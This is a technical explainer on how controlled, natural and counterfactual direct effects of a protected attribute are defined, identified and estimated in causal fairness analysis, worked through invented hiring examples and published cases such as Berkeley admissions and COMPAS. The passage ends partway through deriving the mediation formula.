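# Controlled, natural and counterfactual direct effects in fairness analysis: definitions, assumptions and choice

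## What a direct effect means in a fairness analysis

The direct effect of a protected attribute on a decision is the part of the attribute's influence that does not pass through any other variable in the analysis. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or religion, that law or policy forbids decision-makers to act on. Suppose an employer hires women less often than men. Sex has a direct effect on hiring if the employer marks women down for being women, and an indirect effect if it hires only licensed applicants and fewer women hold the licence.

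Researchers have turned this idea into several quantities, including the controlled, natural and counterfactual direct effects, which can have three different values for the same employer and pool of applicants. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), every notion of a direct effect concerns whether the outcome would have differed had the cause been different while some intermediate variable "remained unchanged". The controlled and natural effects differ in what "unchanged" means. In the controlled effect, everyone has the same value of the intermediate variable, while in the natural effect, each person keeps the value they would have had as a member of the reference group. The counterfactual effect is the natural effect averaged only over people who actually belong to a given group.

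Each of the three direct effects is an estimand, the exact quantity an analysis sets out to learn, defined before anyone chooses data or a method. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), an article in a sociology journal, urges researchers to state their estimand in terms that exist outside any statistical model. This advice is particularly relevant to fairness analysis, where a regression coefficient can be mistaken for "the direct effect". If someone regresses hiring on religion and qualifications, the coefficient for religion is a product of the fitted model. Whether it equals any of the three estimands depends on facts about the applicants and the employer that are not in the regression output.

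### What the raw gap mixes together

X denotes the protected attribute, with x0 for the reference group and x1 for the group thought to be disadvantaged. Y denotes the decision, with Y = 1 when it is favourable. The raw gap, P(Y = 1 | x1) − P(Y = 1 | x0), is the difference between the two groups' success rates. Much of the literature calls it the total variation, and *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as a common starting point for work on fairness. The raw gap is not enough for a fairness analysis, because it can arise in three ways. The attribute may affect the decision directly. It may also change a mediator, a variable such as education that influences the decision. Or the decision may be influenced by a confounder, a variable that the attribute does not cause but that is associated with it in the population.

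Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, use admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where men's admission rate was 14 percentage points above women's, to show that the same gap can arise with or without a direct effect. In their stylised model, a woman applies to a science department with probability 0.5 and a man with probability 0.5 + λ. The university admits an applicant with probability 0.1, plus α if the applicant is a man, plus β if the department is a science department. The gap is therefore α + λβ, where α is the direct effect of sex on admission and λβ is the effect through the choice of department. If α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7, the gap is 14 points with no direct effect. If α = 0.14 and λ = 0, the gap is also 14 points, but men and women choose departments at the same rates and the university favours men. Data on sex and admission alone cannot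 distinguish these two cases, however much is collected.

Data on departments would let an analyst compare men and women within a department. But the comparison has a causal interpretation only if nothing unrecorded, such as the strength of the application, influences both which department people choose and whether they get in. The analyst has to justify this assumption from knowledge of how admissions work.

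Confounding alone can produce a gap of any size. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, imagine a society where education makes people less religious and a company hires only applicants with higher education. The company's hiring therefore differs between believers and non-believers as much as it possibly could. Yet religion doesn't affect the decision, either directly or through where believers choose to live, so the controlled and natural direct effects are both zero. These zeros are correct for direct discrimination but don't explain the disparity, so Zhang and Bareinboim also wanted a separate measure of what they call the spurious part.

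In real data, the three sources are usually mixed. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) decomposes the income disparity between men and women in Adult, a widely used dataset of income records. Women were about 19 percentage points more likely to have a low income, and the analysis attributes about 16 of those points to a direct effect of sex. That figure depends on the analysis's causal assumptions, including which variables it treats as mediators, and a different list of mediators could give a different split.

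### A worked hiring example

An invented company receives applications from two religious groups of equal size. X is the applicant's religious group. Z, the applicant's region of birth, is a confounder. Religion does not affect where applicants were born, but the regional mix differs between the groups, and the company's decisions depend partly on region. M, a professional credential, is a mediator because group membership affects the chance of obtaining it. Y = 1 means the company hires the applicant.

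| | Group x0 | Group x1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants | 50% | 50% |
| Born in region Z = 1 | 20% | 80% |
| Hold the credential (M = 1), whatever the region | 80% | 40% |
| Hiring rate without the credential | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hiring rate with the credential, Z = 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Hiring rate with the credential, Z = 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The company hires x0 applicants at an overall rate of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. It hires credentialed x1 applicants at an average rate of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34, so its overall rate for x1 is 0.4 × 0.34 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.256. The raw gap is 0.256 − 0.52 = −0.264.

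All three sources contribute to that number. Members of x1 hold the credential half as often as members of x0, and it earns them less when they do. Most of them also come from the region where the shortfall is worst. The company treats applicants without the credential identically, so any direct effect appears only among people who have it. This will make the three estimands differ.

### Equations, graphs and potential outcomes

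To say which part of the −0.264 is direct, one needs a description of how the decisions come about. The usual one is a structural causal model: a set of equations, one per variable, that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and an unobserved error term. The error stands for everything else that makes one person differ from another. In the hiring example the two equations that matter most are

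M = f_M(X, U_M)

Y = f_Y(X, M, Z, U_Y)

where U_M and U_Y are the error terms. One way to fill in the equation for Y is to let U_Y be a random number between 0 and 1 and have the company hire whenever it falls below the rate in the table. An applicant from x1 with the credential, born in region Z = 1, gets the job if U_Y is under 0.3. In the example the error terms are independent of one another, apart from whatever history ties region to religion.

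A causal graph shows the same model without the arithmetic. Each variable is a point, with arrows running to it from its direct causes. Here the arrows are X → M, X → Y, M → Y and Z → Y, plus a link between Z and X for their association. As Plečko and Bareinboim stress, the assumptions lie in the missing arrows, because a missing arrow rules out a direct influence, while an arrow allows for one that may be zero. The example has no arrow from Z to M, so it makes the strong assumption that region of birth does not directly affect who obtains the credential.

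The model also represents an intervention that sets X to x1, written do(X = x1), by replacing the equation for X with X = x1 and leaving the other equations unchanged. Leaving them unchanged is an assumption, known as autonomy. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) caution in *Causal Inference* that it does not always hold in real systems, because an intervention can also disturb mechanisms it was meant to leave in place.

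In the hiring example, setting everyone's religion to x1 gives a different hiring rate from the one observed among actual members of x1. It does not change anyone's birthplace, so half the pool still comes from each region. Credentialed applicants are then hired at an average rate of 0.4, and the company hires 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 28% of applicants, compared with 25.6% of actual members of x1. Setting everyone to x0 gives 52% as before, because region makes no difference to that group. The total causal effect of X is therefore −0.24. The remaining −0.024 of the raw gap is confounding, which arises because actual members of x1 come disproportionately from the region where the company treats x1 worst.

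Nobody can assign an adult a religion, let alone a sex or a race, but the change has a more practical reading for the direct path. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013; first published in 2001) describes it as an instruction to employers to treat men's applications as though they were women's. That reading suits a company reviewing a form, but it suits the path through the credential, M, much less well, because M reflects a lifetime of schooling and opportunity.

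Statisticians often write the same ideas as potential outcomes. Y(x) is the decision a given person would receive if X were set to x, and Y(x, m) is the decision they would receive if X were set to x and M to m. M(x) is the credential status they would have if X were set to x. Every applicant has a Y(x0) and a Y(x1), but the company's files contain at most one of them. Wang and colleagues treat potential outcomes, structural equations and graphs as frameworks that can often be translated into each other. In a structural model, Y(x1) for a particular person is the value the equations give when X is set to x1 and that person's error terms stay the same.

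### The standard fairness model

Drawing a complete causal graph is hard when there are dozens of variables, and Plečko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model is a template that avoids most of that work. Every variable goes into one of four groups: the attribute X, the decision Y, the confounders Z (which X does not influence) and the mediators M (which X may influence). Confounders may influence mediators as well as the decision. The analyst need not specify what causes what within Z or within M. The basic version assumes that no unobserved variable links one group to another, except that X and Z may be associated.

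Their example is COMPAS, a program that courts in Broward County, Florida, have used to predict reoffending. It was 9 percentage points more likely to label non-White defendants high-risk than White defendants. Sex and age go into Z, while juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge go into M. The analyst can then ask how much of the 9-point gap runs through each set of variables without having to decide, for example, whether juvenile offences lead to later ones. Later work applies the same template to other settings, including text from language models in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026).

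One drawback of this simplicity is that the data can never show that an analyst has put a variable in the wrong group, because, as Zhang and Bareinboim point out, the template is compatible with any pattern of observed data on the four groups. This mistake would be easy to make with location. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a confounder, but in Zhang and Bareinboim's religious-hiring example the applicant's location is a mediator, because believers move closer to places of worship. Both choices make sense in their settings. Birthplace is easier to classify, and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) treats it as a confounder.

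### Three levels of causal question

The three direct effects differ in what kind of evidence could determine them. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, sorts causal questions into three levels: what we observe, what would happen under an intervention, and what would have happened to the same people if circumstances had been different.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented medical example in which observational, interventional and counterfactual questions have very different answers. Doctors prescribe a drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that in this population appears only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. In the observational data, 74% of patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But if everyone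 were given the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one were. The drug does harm on average, and it looked beneficial because doctors gave it mostly to people who were likely to live anyway. The counterfactual result is that about 2% of the patients who went without the drug and died would have lived had they taken it. No trial could measure that share directly, because patients who have died untreated cannot then be given the drug.

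Wang and colleagues use a smaller example. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly, and you say heads and lose. As a policy, saying heads has the same expected payoff as saying tails, so the interventional effect of the choice is zero. But given that you said heads and lost, saying tails would have won you $10,000.

The hiring example has the same structure. Take the applicants from x1 who hold the credential and were born in region Z = 1. The company rejects 70% of them, and we want to know what share of those rejected it would have hired had they belonged to x0 and still held the credential. Even if the company could run perfect experiments, randomly changing the religion shown on application forms, it would learn only that such applicants succeed 30% of the time as x1 and 60% of the time as x0. If a single error term U_Y determines the outcome in both cases, as in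 the threshold rule above, everyone who succeeds as x1 would also succeed as x0. The rejected applicants who would have been hired are then those with U_Y between 0.3 and 0.6, so the share is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. But if an applicant's outcome as x1 is independent of their outcome as x0, because different recruiters with different tastes handle the two groups, the share is 60%. Both versions of the equation fit every experimental result equally well, as do others that give shares as high as 86%.

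Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general form of this, the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that data from one level are almost always insufficient to answer questions at a higher level. Observational data alone do not determine the results of experiments, and experimental data alone do not determine counterfactuals. An analyst can still answer higher-level questions by adding assumptions about the structural model. According to *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note, computing counterfactual statements requires knowing the structural equations or some of their properties.

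The controlled direct effect belongs to the interventional level. It compares average hiring when X is x1 and when X is x0, with the credential set to the same chosen value for everyone. One can at least imagine measuring it by forging application forms, randomising both entries and counting the offers. The natural and counterfactual direct effects belong to the counterfactual level. Both require the decision an applicant would receive as a member of x1 with the credential status that same applicant would have had as a member of x0, and no applicant can be observed as a member of both groups. Maasch, Gan and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination*, and it is partly why they prefer the controlled effect.

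### Direct relative to what

Pearl describes a direct effect as an influence not mediated by other variables *in the model*. The statistician Stijn Vansteelandt makes the same qualification in the lecture slides *Direct and indirect effects*, describing the direct effect as the part that does not pass through "a given set of potential mediators". Other causal claims can also depend on the model. *Causes and Explanations*, a paper on what it means for one event to cause another, notes that two closely related models can give different answers about whether it did.

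Berkeley is the clearest example. When the stylised model omits department, the whole 14-point advantage of men is a direct effect of sex, but adding department, with α = 0, reduces the direct effect to zero even though nothing about the university has changed. Similarly, in the hiring example, an analyst who never recorded the credential would have to call all of the −0.24 direct, although part of it arises because the groups hold the credential at different rates.

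Adding mediators does not always improve an analysis. Suppose the company's recruiters give each applicant an interview score, marking members of x1 harshly because of their religion, and a manager then hires strictly by score. If the score is left out of the graph, the harsh marking is part of the direct effect. If the score is included as a mediator, religion influences hiring only through the score, so the direct effect of religion on the manager's decision is zero. That result is true of the manager but would badly mislead as a statement about the company, and an analyst cannot determine from the hiring data whether the manager or the company is under examination.

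## The controlled direct effect

The controlled direct effect is the average change in the decision when X changes from x0 to x1 and everyone has the same value m of the mediator:

CDE(m) = E[Y(x1, m)] − E[Y(x0, m)]

E is the average over the whole population. In the hiring example, CDE(1) compares two imaginary versions of the applicant pool. Everyone holds the credential in both versions, but the company treats all applicants as members of x1 in the first and as members of x0 in the second. CDE(0) is the same comparison with nobody holding the credential.

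Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2020), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, trace this way of defining direct effects to a 1992 paper by the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland and to Pearl's 2001 paper. In an older tradition, social scientists defined the direct effect as a regression coefficient.

Pearl first defines the controlled direct effect for a single person as Y(x1, m) − Y(x0, m). Take an applicant born in region Z = 1 whose error term U_Y is 0.4. If this applicant has the credential, the threshold rule means the company would hire them as a member of x0, because 0.4 is below 0.6, but not as a member of x1, because 0.4 is above 0.3. The individual effect at m = 1 is therefore −1. At m = 0 it is zero, since the company would reject the applicant in either group. Pearl also gives a yes-or-no definition: X has a controlled direct effect on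 a person's outcome if changing X would change the outcome at some setting of the other variables. X has such an effect for this applicant because changing X changes the outcome at m = 1, even though it doesn't at m = 0.

The population effect is the average of these individual effects. If everyone had the credential, 10% of applicants born in region Z = 0 (those with U_Y between 0.5 and 0.6) would get the job as members of x0 but not as members of x1. In region Z = 1 the share is 30%. Half the pool comes from each region, so CDE(1) = −(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = −0.20. The company treats applicants without the credential the same in both groups, so CDE(0) = 0.

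Strictly, Pearl's definition fixes every other direct cause of the decision. Here that would include region, so the effect would be −0.10 in one region and −0.30 in the other. This example instead follows Maasch and colleagues, who fix only the mediators and average over the confounders. The −0.20 therefore depends partly on who applies. If members of x1 made up only 10% of applicants, 26% of the pool would come from region Z = 1, and CDE(1) would be about −0.15, even though the company treated each applicant exactly as before.

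### Why an experiment can measure it

Nobody can observe an individual effect. But the average of the individual differences equals the difference between two averages, and each average can come from a different set of people. In the experiment with forged application forms, the experimenter would choose the religion and the credential on each form at random and draw the region of birth in the same proportions as in the real pool. The company would respond favourably to 60% of the credentialed x0 forms, 40% of the credentialed x1 forms and 20% of the forms without the credential. Subtracting gives CDE(1) = −0.20 and CDE(0) = 0. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for applied researchers, describes controlled direct effects as the simplest in a class of effects that an experiment could, in principle, measure.

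The experiment gives the right answer whether or not the same error term determines an applicant's outcome in both groups. With a single threshold, 30% of credentialed applicants from region Z = 1 would get the job only as members of x0, and none would get it only as members of x1. With separate recruiters who judge independently, these figures are 42% and 12%. The difference is 30 percentage points in both cases, so the controlled direct effect does not have the ambiguity of the counterfactual question about rejected applicants.

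The experimenter has to randomise both the cause and the mediator. *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014) gives the example of an educational programme (the cause), students' homework (the mediator) and their exam scores (the outcome). If investigators randomise only the programme, students still decide how much homework to do, and something unrecorded, such as motivation, may affect both their homework and their scores. Comparing students who did equal amounts of homework doesn't remove this problem and can even create a spurious association between the programme and the scores.

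A variation on the hiring example, without regions, shows how large the error can be. Suppose half of each religious group is highly motivated and the company's records don't show who. In x0, 80% of people hold the credential whether or not they are motivated. In x1, where the credential is harder to get, 80% of motivated people hold it and no one else does. Among credentialed x0 applicants, the company hires 70% of the motivated and 50% of the others, and both rates would be 10 percentage points lower for x1. CDE(1) is then −0.10. But the company hires 60% of credentialed x0 applicants, who are a mixture, and 60% of credentialed x1 applicants, who are all motivated, so an analyst who compared credential holders would find no difference. *Estimation of controlled direct effects* (Goetgeluk, Vansteelandt and Goetghebeur, 2008) likewise warns that the cause's coefficient in a regression that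 adjusts for a mediator can be a misleading measure of the direct effect, even when researchers assign the cause at random.

### Estimating it from records

An analyst who has only the company's files needs assumptions to take the place of the two randomisations. Maasch and colleagues take them from a 2011 paper by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele on the definition, identification and bounds of controlled direct effects:

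Y(x, m) ⊥ X | Z (no unmeasured confounding of X and Y)

Y(x, m) ⊥ M | X, Z (no unmeasured confounding of M and Y)

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the people being compared must match on the variables after the bar. In the hiring example, the condition on X and Y means that members of the two religions born in the same region would do equally well on average if the company treated them all as members of the same group and they all had the same credential status. The condition on M and Y means that, among people of the same religion and region, those who hold the credential would do no better than those who don't if everyone held it. In the variation above, unrecorded motivation violated this second condition. The question of how often either condition is believable in real discrimination data applies to all three direct effects.

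Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2020), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*, a companion to the paper on definitions, add two further kinds of assumption. Consistency means that someone who actually has X = x and M = m receives the decision Y(x, m), so that setting the variables to those values would have changed nothing for them. Positivity means that the population contains people with every combination of values that the formula uses. With these assumptions, the derivation takes four steps:

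E[Y(x, m)] = Σ_z E[Y(x, m) | z] P(z)

= Σ_z E[Y(x, m) | x, z] P(z)

= Σ_z E[Y(x, m) | x, m, z] P(z)

= Σ_z E[Y | x, m, z] P(z)

The opening line splits the population by region. The next line replaces everyone from a region with that region's members of group x, which the condition on X and Y permits. The condition on M and Y then lets the analyst look only at those members who also have M = m. Consistency finally replaces their potential outcome with the decision in the file. Doing this for x1 and x0 and subtracting gives the adjustment formula:

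CDE(m) = Σ_z (E[Y | x1, m, z] − E[Y | x0, m, z]) P(z)

For credential holders in the hiring example, this is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.6) + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.6) = −0.20, which matches the experiment. Comparing all credential holders without adjusting for region would give 0.34 − 0.60 = −0.26, which includes confounding by region.

Including region in a regression doesn't guarantee the right answer either. An ordinary least-squares regression of hiring on religion, credential and region, with no interaction terms, gives religion a coefficient of about −0.14, even with unlimited data. This is neither CDE(0) nor CDE(1), because the regression fits one penalty for everyone, while the company penalizes only people with the credential. The adjustment formula avoids the problem by comparing the religious groups separately at each combination of credential and region.

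Neither condition concerns confounding between X and M. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, a review of epidemiological studies, lists four types of confounding that can distort a mediation analysis, of which only cause-outcome and mediator-outcome confounding matter for the controlled direct effect. Suppose members of x1 tend to grow up far from the nearest exam centre, for historical reasons not caused by their religion, and distance affects hiring only through who obtains the credential. Without data on distance, an analyst can't say how much of the credential gap religion causes. But CDE(1) concerns a pool in which everyone holds the credential, so it doesn't matter how they came to hold it. In *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*, Nguyen and colleagues state the general rule that an analyst who wants only the average of Y(x, m) can ignore variables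 that confound only the cause and the mediator.

For the same reason, CDE(m) doesn't change when the effect of X on M changes. Pearl illustrates this with a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots directly but prevents pregnancies, which also cause clots. The pill's total effect on clots depends on how likely the women taking it are to become pregnant, but its direct effect, with pregnancy held fixed, does not. Similarly, if a training scheme raised the share of x1 with the credential from 40% to 80%, the company's raw hiring gap would shrink, but CDE(1) would remain −0.20.

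### When X influences a confounder of M and Y

The adjustment formula assumes that X does not influence the variables in Z. But X often influences a variable that affects both the mediator and the decision, called an intermediate confounder and written L. In another variation without regions, L = 1 means that an applicant attended university. Religious group affects who attends, and attendance affects both who obtains the credential and whom the company hires.

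| | Group x0 | Group x1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attended university (L = 1) | 50% | 25% |
| Hold the credential, among L = 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Hold the credential, among L = 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Hiring rate with the credential, L = 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Hiring rate with the credential, L = 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

If the analyst ignores university, the comparison of credential holders is distorted, because most people with the credential are graduates. Graduates make up 90% of credential holders in x0 and 75% in x1, so the company hires 76% of credential holders in x0 and 65% in x1, a difference of −0.11. If the analyst treats L like any other confounder and compares graduates with graduates, the difference is −0.05. That comparison leaves out religion's influence on hiring through university attendance, which the controlled direct effect should include because it fixes the credential but not university.

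Analysts can get the right answer with a sequential formula, an instance of what epidemiologists call the g-formula:

E[Y(x, m)] = Σ_z Σ_l E[Y | x, m, l, z] P(l | x, z) P(z)

The difference from ordinary adjustment is the term P(l | x, z). Each group keeps its own distribution of L, which follows from setting X to x, while M is fixed at m. The derivation is the same as before, except that the analyst also splits people by L before looking at those with M = m. The condition on M and Y is therefore weaker, requiring Y(x, m) to be independent of M among people with the same X, L and Z.

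If everyone has the credential, the average for x0 is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.60, and for x1 it is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.45. CDE(1) is therefore −0.15. Of this, −0.05 comes from the company treating equally educated people differently, and −0.10 comes from a smaller share of x1 having gone to university.

The second part is direct by definition because it doesn't pass through the credential, but that doesn't settle whether it's evidence of discrimination by the company. An analyst who regards a degree as a legitimate qualification should fix L as well as M, which gives −0.05. The standard fairness model leads analysts toward this choice because it places every variable of this kind among the mediators. Fixing L also requires that university attendance and hiring have no unmeasured common cause.

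Maasch and colleagues note that the natural direct effect is more restrictive, because identifying it normally rules out confounders of M and Y that X influences. They use the ordinary adjustment formula and assume structures in which adjusting for such confounders causes no bias. They refer readers to other estimators for cases where this assumption fails.

### Bounds when a confounder is missing

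The sequential formula cannot be used if the confounder of M and Y is unmeasured. The data may still limit the possible values of the effect, as long as X and Y have no unmeasured confounding. *Improved estimation of controlled direct effects in the presence of unmeasured confounding* (2005) computed these limits for binary variables using linear programming, which finds the largest and smallest values that fit a set of constraints.

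We can work out simple bounds on CDE(1) by hand for the original hiring example. In x0, 80% of people hold the credential and the company hires 60% of them, so at least 48% of the group would get the job if everyone held the credential. We can't tell from the data whether the remaining 20% would have been hired with it, so the figure could be as high as 68%. For x1, with the two regions weighted equally, the same reasoning gives a range of 16% to 76%. So CDE(1) must lie between 0.16 − 0.68 = −0.52 and 0.76 − 0.48 = 0.28.

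The range narrows if we assume that the credential never prevents anyone from being hired. Everyone hired without it would then also have been hired with it, which raises the minimum to 52% for x0 and 28% for x1. The bounds on CDE(1) become −0.40 and 0.24. This range still includes zero, so an analyst who doubts that region is the only confounder of credential and hiring could not tell from these data whether the company favours x0, x1 or neither.

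### A different effect for each value of the mediator

The controlled direct effect is a function of m, with one value for each level of the mediator M. These values are equal when X and M do not interact, meaning that the effect of X is the same at every level of M. In the hiring example, X and M do interact, so the values differ.

In Pearl's medical example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin may strengthen or weaken the drug's effect on the disease. A doctor deciding whether to encourage aspirin during treatment needs to know the drug's direct effect both with and without aspirin, since an average of the two would not help. Pearl calls this kind of question prescriptive because m represents a policy under consideration, and he advises setting m to match that policy. CDE(1) is the relevant figure for a company that will soon require the credential of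 every applicant.

Some values of m could never hold for everyone. *Illustrating implications of misaligned causal questions and statistics* (Kawahara, McGrath and Young, 2025) discusses a trial of oestrogen therapy for prostate cancer in which some men died of cardiovascular disease first. The controlled direct effect on deaths from cancer is defined for a world in which nobody can die of anything else, which no treatment could bring about. Fairness analysts can face the same problem if, for example, they fix everyone's work experience at 20 years when many applicants are 25 years old.

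A zero at one value of m is also weak evidence of equal treatment, because X can directly influence Y and still have no controlled direct effect at that value. In the hiring example, CDE(0) is zero although religion has a direct influence on hiring. An effect can also average out to zero at a given m if the company favours x1 in one region and x0 in the other. Maasch and colleagues write that the controlled direct effect is non-zero if and only if X is a direct cause of Y, but the "if" half fails for a single value of m, as these examples show. The "only if" half is right, because changing X while fixing every mediator can't change the outcome if X has no direct influence on it.

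*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* warns that the difference between the total effect and the controlled direct effect loses its causal meaning when X and M interact. If religion had no influence on the credential and 80% of both groups held it, there would be no indirect effect, and the total effect would be 0.8 × (−0.20) = −0.16. Yet subtracting CDE(0) = 0 would leave −0.16, and subtracting CDE(1) = −0.20 would leave +0.04. Splitting the total effect into direct and indirect parts therefore requires a different definition of the direct effect.

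### The weighted effect

For a single figure, Maasch and colleagues average the controlled direct effects over the distribution of the mediator in the whole population:

WCDE = Σ_m CDE(m) P(m)

They credit the expression to Pearl's 2000 book, where it appears without a name. In the hiring example, 60% of applicants hold the credential, so the weighted effect is 0.6 × (−0.20) + 0.4 × 0 = −0.12. This is still an interventional quantity. The experiment with application forms would measure it if the experimenter put the credential on 60% of the forms, chosen at random. In Nguyen and colleagues' terms, it is a generalised direct effect, in which each person receives a mediator value drawn at random from the same known distribution in both arms of the comparison.

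Averaging makes the result easier to report but less informative. Suppose the company also favoured x1 by 30 points among applicants without the credential. The weighted effect would then be 0.6 × (−0.20) + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0, even though the company would be treating nearly everyone differently according to religion. Maasch and colleagues advise caution about zero values for this reason. An analyst who has computed each CDE(m) has little reason to report only the average.

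The weighted effect can also be impossible to compute. Combining its definition with the adjustment formula gives

WCDE = Σ_m Σ_z (E[Y | x1, m, z] − E[Y | x0, m, z]) P(z) P(m)

The weights multiply the share of people with each value of Z by the share with each value of M, as if the two were unrelated. Suppose region Z = 1 has no exam centre and nobody born there holds the credential. Half of all applicants come from that region and some applicants from the other region hold the credential, so P(Z = 1) P(M = 1) is positive. The formula therefore needs the hiring rate of credentialed applicants from region Z = 1, but there are no such applicants. CDE(1) needs the same missing rate, while CDE(0) can still be computed. The lecture material *Types of path-specific causal mediation effects* rules this out with a positivity requirement that every value of X must occur at every value of the confounders,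 and the chosen value of M must occur at every combination of X and the confounders.

The analyst can avoid the gap by using P(m, z), the share of people who have each combination, as the weights, so that combinations nobody has receive no weight. In an experiment, the lottery for the credential would then use different odds for each region. Nguyen and colleagues allow this because their mediator distribution may depend on characteristics that precede the cause. The analyst still needs members of both religious groups in every combination that occurs.

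Changing the weights changes the estimand, though, even when no combination is missing. In the original hiring example, 72% of applicants from region Z = 0 hold the credential, compared with 48% from region Z = 1, because most people there belong to x1. Weighting by the actual combinations gives 0.5 × 0.72 × (−0.10) + 0.5 × 0.48 × (−0.30) = −0.108. This is closer to zero than −0.12 because it gives less weight to credentialed applicants from region Z = 1, whom the company penalises most.

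## The natural direct effect

The natural direct effect is the average change in the decision when X changes from x0 to x1 and each person keeps the mediator value they would have had under x0:

NDE = E[Y(x1, M(x0))] − E[Y(x0)]

In the nested term Y(x1, M(x0)), M(x0) is the credential status an applicant would have as a member of x0. The whole term is the decision the same applicant would receive as a member of x1 with that credential status. In Y(x0), both the group membership and the credential status correspond to x0.

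If the earlier applicant, born in region Z = 1 with error term U_Y = 0.4, had the credential, the company would hire them as a member of x0 but not as a member of x1. Suppose they would obtain the credential only as a member of x0. Their natural direct effect is then −1, even though they would not have the credential as a member of x1.

If all applicants belonged to x0, 80% would hold the credential and the company would hire 52%. If the company treated them all as members of x1 but they kept those credentials, it would hire 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 36%, so the natural direct effect is −0.16. This is larger in magnitude than the weighted controlled effect of −0.12 because the company penalises only people who hold the credential, and only 60% of actual applicants hold it, compared with 80% here.

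### Prescriptive and descriptive effects

Pearl contrasts the controlled direct effect, which he calls prescriptive, with the natural direct effect, which he calls descriptive because each person's mediator keeps the value it would have had without the treatment. In his aspirin example, a patient takes aspirin only when on a drug, and the drug works for this patient only in combination with aspirin. Giving the drug while keeping aspirin at zero, its level without the drug, would do nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. The controlled direct effect is not zero if we fix aspirin at an effective dose, because the drug then works.

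The natural effect is useful to a manufacturer planning a version of the drug that doesn't cause headaches. Patients on the new version would take as much aspirin as they do without the drug, which might be none for some people and a daily dose for others. No controlled effect describes that population, because each is defined with everybody taking the same dose. Pearl points out that the manufacturer's plan disables one causal path, from the drug to headaches, without fixing any variable in the model or changing the other causes of headaches.

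### Why the nested outcome is counterfactual

In the experiment with forged application forms, the experimenter could choose the credential status on each form. To measure the natural effect, the experimenter would have to give each person treated as x1 the credential status that person would have had as a member of x0. Pearl credits Robins and Greenland with observing that this would require testing the same people under both conditions. Members of x1 were raised in that group, so we can't observe what they would have achieved with a different upbringing. Getting around this would require treating X as two variables, the religion the company sees and the religion that shaped the applicant's education, and changing them separately.

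*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) distinguishes this problem from the ordinary one of missing potential outcomes. We never see both Y(x0) and Y(x1) for the same person, but we see each for some people. By contrast, nobody can belong to x1 and have a mediator value that only x0 would have produced. Some members of x1 would have had the same credential status in either group, so their actual decision is also their nested outcome, but the records don't show who they are.

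### Conditions for computing it from records

An analyst can still work out the average nested outcome, under stronger assumptions than the controlled effect requires. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of open problems in causal inference, lists two additional assumptions: no unmeasured confounding of X and M, and cross-world independence. Nguyen and colleagues also show that the positivity requirement changes.

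| Condition | Controlled effect, CDE(m) | Natural effect, NDE |
|---|---|---|
| Y(x, m) ⊥ X, given Z | Required | Required |
| Y(x, m) ⊥ M, given X and Z | Required, but the analyst may also adjust for an intermediate confounder L | Required, normally with no intermediate confounder |
| M(x0) ⊥ X, given Z | Not required | Required |
| Y(x1, m) ⊥ M(x0), given Z | Not required | Required |
| Positivity | At each value of Z, both groups include people with the chosen m | At each value of Z, x1 includes people with every mediator value found in x0 |

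The condition M(x0) ⊥ X means that members of x1, had they belonged to x0, would have obtained the credential as often as members of x0 from the same region do. It fails in the earlier case where members of x1 tend to grow up far from an exam centre for historical reasons. Suppose that, because of the distance, only 60% of them would have obtained the credential even as members of x0. The true natural direct effect would then be about −0.13, but an analyst without data on distance would still calculate −0.16. CDE(1) would remain −0.20, and the analyst would calculate it correctly.

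Cross-world independence, Y(x1, m) ⊥ M(x0), concerns two potential outcomes of the same person under different values of X. It means that if everyone from a given region belonged to x1 and had credential status m, those who would hold the credential as members of x0 would do just as well as those who would not hold it. The condition is true in the hiring example because U_M and U_Y are independent. In real data, no experiment can check it because nobody belongs to both groups.

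### The mediation formula

The derivation starts with people from a single region, z:

E[Y(x1, M(x0)) | z]

= Σ_m E[Y(x1, m) | M(x0) = m, z] P(M(x0) = m | z)

= Σ_m E[Y(x1, m) | z] P(M(x0) = m | z)  **(cross-world independence)**

= Σ_m E[Y(x1, m) | z] P(m | x0, z)

= Σ_m E[Y | x1, m, z] P(m | x0, z)

The first step groups people by the credential status they would have had as members of x0. For those with M(x0) = m, the nested outcome Y(x1, M(x0)) equals Y(x1, m).

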